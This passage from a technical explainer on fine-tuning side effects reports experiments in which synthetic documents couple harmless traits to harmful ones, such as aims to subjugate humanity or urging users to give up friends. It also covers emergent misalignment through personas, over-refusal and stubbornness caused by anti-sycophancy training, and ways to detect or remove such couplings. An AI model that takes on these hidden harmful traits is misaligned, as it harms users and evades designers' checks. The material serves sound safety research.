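| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Tells users to give up human friends |

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopaedia entries and news articles, that described both behaviours. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of words of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict the text. They then trained each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours.

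The rate of the other behaviour stayed at 0% after either stage alone, but after both stages it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and character. Thus a model trained in its second stage only to express interest in quantum research could also say that it aimed to subjugate humanity.

To check whether any further training would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the second stage with training on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe, such as preferring cats or explaining science like a schoolteacher. On Qwen3.5-9B, the measured behaviour appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after the original second stage. This is weaker evidence for Acaciawl, because the instructions for writing its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky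 contained no such rule, and their couplings were just as selective.

Each rate comes from ten responses to each of ten questions, and the error bars show variation between samples, not between training runs. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but noise of that size can't account for a rise from 0% to 49% or more.

Couplings can also form chains. The researchers added 1,000 documents about another character who shared Ducky's dislike of human friendships and recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Although no document described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses after training on the rubber-duck style alone. Equivalent chains produced the third behaviour in 71% of responses for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. A designer therefore couldn't find these links by searching the training data for documents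 that mention both the wanted behaviour and the bad one.

The direction of training matters too. Training on the preference for acacia trees brought out the preference for owls in every response, and training on conquest brought out quantum research in 97%. But training the model to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber-duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned not to sound like a duck because the training answers were written in an ordinary voice.

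### Unlearning the second behaviour first

Hahm and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted behaviour before it appeared. After the document stage, they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that minimises

−(2/β) E[ log σ( −β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ) ]

over examples of the unwanted behaviour. As in DPO, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, but there is no preferred response. Differentiating the loss shows how it differs from gradient ascent, because each example's gradient has the weight

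2σ( β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ).

This weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely, so training pushes the response's probability down less and less. With β = 0.1, the researchers' setting, the weight falls to 0.24 once the response's log-probability has dropped by 20.

After 50 NPO steps, the researchers trained each model on the wanted behaviour as before. That behaviour then appeared in 98% to 100% of responses, and the unwanted one stayed at 0% for all three characters.

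The unwanted behaviour was already at 0% before unlearning, so a search that ranks checkpoints by their current trait rates would tend to reject this step. Such a search could also reject the training on worked solutions in the earlier coding example.

The difficulty is knowing that the coupling exists. The researchers had built it themselves, so they could write 1,000 examples of exactly the behaviour to prevent. They report no control in which the model unlearned something irrelevant, which would show whether the unlearning had to target the right behaviour. They also report no test of whether the protection survives longer training. Their documents made up about half of the words in the first stage. In real pretraining, a coupling would have to form from much sparser and less consistent descriptions, and Hahm and colleagues do not establish whether this happens.

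Projecting the unwanted behaviour's direction out of a steering vector may not break the coupling between the two behaviours. When the researchers steered Qwen3.5-9B's activations towards the wanted behaviour, without any second stage, the unwanted one appeared in up to 60–90% of responses at the most effective settings. After they projected out the unwanted behaviour's direction, the figure was still 60–80%. These figures come from only ten responses per setting.

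### The persona account

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning it on one behaviour selects a character that behaves that way. That character's other traits then appear too. Hahm and colleagues credit this hypothesis to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), and it fits OpenAI's finding of persona features in misaligned models.

The argument resembles Bayes' rule. If c is a character and D a set of training examples (x_i, y_i), then

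P(c | D) ∝ P(c) Π P(y_i | x_i, c),

and the rate of another trait t is

Σ_c P(c | D) P(t | c).

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a careful character has a probability of 99.9% and a reckless one 0.1%. The careful character writes insecure code for 5% of ordinary requests, and the reckless one for 90%. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the reckless character by 18, so three examples raise its probability to 85%. If the reckless character gives harmful advice in 60% of answers and the careful one never does, the rate of harmful advice rises from 0.06% to 51%, even though no example contained advice.

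If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the control experiment by Betley and colleagues. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model processed the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations mainly reflected the speaker described in the prompt. Nadaf found a small set of directions for this difference in each of four unrelated subjects, and the four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

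Adding these directions to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. So the model had a structure that could produce broad misalignment before anyone trained it on bad examples.

The evidence that training selects a character according to apparent intent is weaker. In Nadaf's own runs, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the same kind of code with an educational request led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This is the reverse of the earlier finding. The expected difference appeared only in the first gradient step, where it was about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared. All of these results come from one model, and Nadaf cites other work in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear in open-weight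 models.

### Attempts to remove the persona

If the coupling works through a persona, removing that persona should prevent the side effect. Nadaf compared several ways to do this. For some, Nadaf measured a margin rather than the rate of misaligned answers. The margin is the average log-probability of fixed misaligned answers minus that of fixed aligned ones, so a higher margin means the model leans more towards the misaligned answers.

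| Intervention | When it acts | Broad misalignment | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove persona directions from activations | During fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | The trained bad advice disappeared too |
| Remove them from the weight gradient | During fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | No benefit |
| Block weight changes that misaligned models share | During fine-tuning | Margin fell by 0.54 (random block: 0.15) | Model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request |
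| Subtract the persona part of the weight change | After fine-tuning | No reduction | That part was only 0.3% of the change |
| Separate a general disposition from the ability to portray it, then remove it | After fine-tuning | No selective reduction | Portrayal fell more than misalignment |
| Remove persona directions from the weights | After fine-tuning | Easy to restore | About 97% of the directions formed again |
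| Remove them from activations | While answering | Fell by 36% | No cost measured |

Removing the directions from activations during fine-tuning worked best, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Losing the trained advice would matter little to a designer here, because that advice was bad. It matters more whether the method also blocks updates with a good purpose, such as teaching warmth. A harmless fine-tuning run kept all of its trained behaviour, but Nadaf measured this on the same alignment scale as the misalignment, so the result is not independent evidence that the method preserves useful training.

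To check whether editing the finished weights had really removed the persona, Nadaf used a form of relapse test that needs no retraining. The test adds the persona directions to the model's activations in increasing amounts until the margin starts to rise. If the edit had worked, this should have taken a larger amount than in an unedited model, but it took the same amount. Other edits might still succeed, because all three edits to finished weights used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, and Nadaf assessed them by margins rather than by sampled answers.

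Steering a model away from a persona can increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the steering. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but designers should not assume that steering away from a trait has the same effect as deleting its direction.

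### Whether removals also have side effects

When adding one trait changes another, removing the first may not reverse the change. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, warmth training made all five models less accurate, but coldness training clearly improved only one of the three models they tried it on. The effects of removing a trait therefore have to be tested directly.

The best-documented side effect of reducing sycophancy is stubbornness. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models first answered 1,000 questions wrongly, and a simulated user then hesitantly offered the right answer. The models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections after supervised fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data, compared with 64.8% to 79.6% with the paper's proposed RL method.

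This can be explained without a persona. If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can get every one right by ignoring users. A3's harmless counterparts guard against this overcorrection.

However, better data may not remove the link entirely. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing one of the two behaviours often sacrificed the other, even when they optimised both together. Giving in to unsupported pressure and accepting good evidence used overlapping neurons and attention heads. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how models responded when the user or a reliable source endorsed the same position. Measures against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt the position in both cases, and the two declines correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones.

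How strongly changing one trait affects another depends partly on the test. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model has no space to finish its reasoning, but this effect mostly disappears when the model has enough space. A designer who tests with very short answers could therefore reject an update for a side effect that would rarely appear in normal use.

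There seems to be no published measurement of whether making a model less flattering also makes it harsher. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) steered a model's activations away from sycophancy, without training it, and report in *Beacon* a different shift, from open agreement to hedging. Total errors fell, but the share of errors that were hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%. The test had 45 items, and these percentages fit an increase from four cases to seven, so the result is a reason to measure hedging separately but not evidence that it became more common.

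There is better evidence that reducing harmful answers can increase refusals, as in the ten-trait searches by Anthropic's agents. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that unlearning refusals in one subject could make a model misaligned in others. Adding ordinary training on examples from the affected subjects largely restored the model's behaviour there while keeping refusals low in the target subject.

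Research on stereotypes comes closest to a full table of side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) targeted one kind of bias at a time and scored the models on each kind, using a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes (higher is better). Targeting racial bias lowered the average score by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on professions. Targeting bias about professions lowered the score on professions by 3.16. A lower score may reflect poorer language rather than stronger stereotypes, so a designer's table should list the two separately.

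### Estimating side effects from short trials

A designer can make such a table before committing to a full sequence:

1. Start every trial from the same checkpoint, and train each candidate update on it for a fraction of the planned length.
2. Train one more copy on neutral data for the same number of steps.
3. Measure every trait and ability on all the copies.
4. Subtract the neutral copy's rate from each of the others.

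If U_i is a short trial of update i, U_0 is the neutral trial and r_j is the rate of trait j, the estimated effect is

e_ij = r_j(U_i(θ)) − r_j(U_0(θ)).

In this invented example, the starting checkpoint flatters in 40% of responses, rejects 10% of valid corrections and refuses 5% of harmless requests.

| Trial update | Flattery | Valid corrections rejected | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
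| Neutral data | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Against flattery | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| Against harmful advice | 37% | 12% | 14% |

The update against flattery raises the share of valid corrections that the model rejects from 10% to 24%, so its training data need more cases where the user is right. The update against harmful advice needs more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Detecting a rise from 10% to 24% takes about 109 independent responses per model by the earlier sample-size formula, while detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800.

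A trial can also be too short. When Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code, the probability of misaligned answers shifted quickly in both cases and diverged only after about 40 steps. A shorter trial without the secure-code control could have raised a false alarm about harmless data.

A designer can get a warning with even less effort by using a system prompt to ask for the wanted behaviour. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, such prompts brought out the coupled behaviour in 45% to 56% of responses without the second training stage. Asking models to be warm also lowered their accuracy, but the loss was smaller and less consistent than the one Ibrahim and colleagues found after training. A designer who finds no coupling by prompting therefore can't rule out that training would produce one.

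Gradients may help too. Nadaf computed how far the first optimiser step would move the margin on each test prompt, and these predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement over training. But the method mostly predicted which prompts move under any training. It predicted a larger effect for ordinary chat data than for insecure code, so it would have ranked these updates in the wrong order. It seems better suited to choosing sensitive test prompts than to choosing updates.

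These methods fill only the columns that the designer has thought of. Few people, for example, would test whether a model that talks like a rubber duck recommends whisky to classmates. One remedy is to have a judge compare the original and trial models' answers to a wide range of ordinary questions and describe any differences. The designer can then add a column for each worrying difference.

### Why side effects may not add up

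The table describes each update applied to one checkpoint. For a sequence, the designer also needs to know whether update i changes the effect of update k. The interaction on trait j is

I_ikj = r_j(U_k(U_i(θ))) − r_j(U_i(θ)) − r_j(U_k(θ)) + r_j(θ).

If the effects add, the interaction I is zero. In the invented table, the rate of rejected corrections after both updates would then be 24 + 12 − 10 = 26%. If the designer runs both updates and measures 40%, I is 14 percentage points.

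The experiments with documents are an extreme case. On Qwen3.5-9B, the document stage and the question-and-answer stage each left the unwanted behaviour at 0% when used alone. Together they raised it to between 49% and 93%, so the whole increase came from their interaction. From a table of single updates, a designer would have predicted no side effect. Repeating the trials after each accepted update is therefore worthwhile, especially after one that trains the model on documents.

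The effects of two updates sometimes fail to add up only because of the scale used to measure them. If each update alone lowers flattery from 40% to 10%, adding the changes in percentage points predicts a rate of −20%, which is impossible. Adding them in log-odds predicts 1.8%. A designer can use the log-odds prediction as the expected result and check whether the measured rate differs from it. A measured rate of zero first needs a small correction because its log-odds are infinite.

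Couplings can also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so the designer has to measure both. In Nadaf's experiments, training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural log-probability), while training on bad medical advice raised the margin on financial questions by only 11.

Nadaf also trained one model on a fixed amount of bad data from four subjects and compared it with a merger of four models, each trained on one of the subjects. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did. On the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, merging came out 9.2 nats higher. The sign of an interaction can depend on the measure, so the designer should confirm any important interaction by sampling responses and counting how many show the trait.

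With five candidate updates, testing each one alone takes six runs, including the neutral one. Testing every ordered pair takes 20 more if the designer has saved the checkpoints. If that is too many runs, the designer should first test the pairs that will follow one another in the planned sequence.
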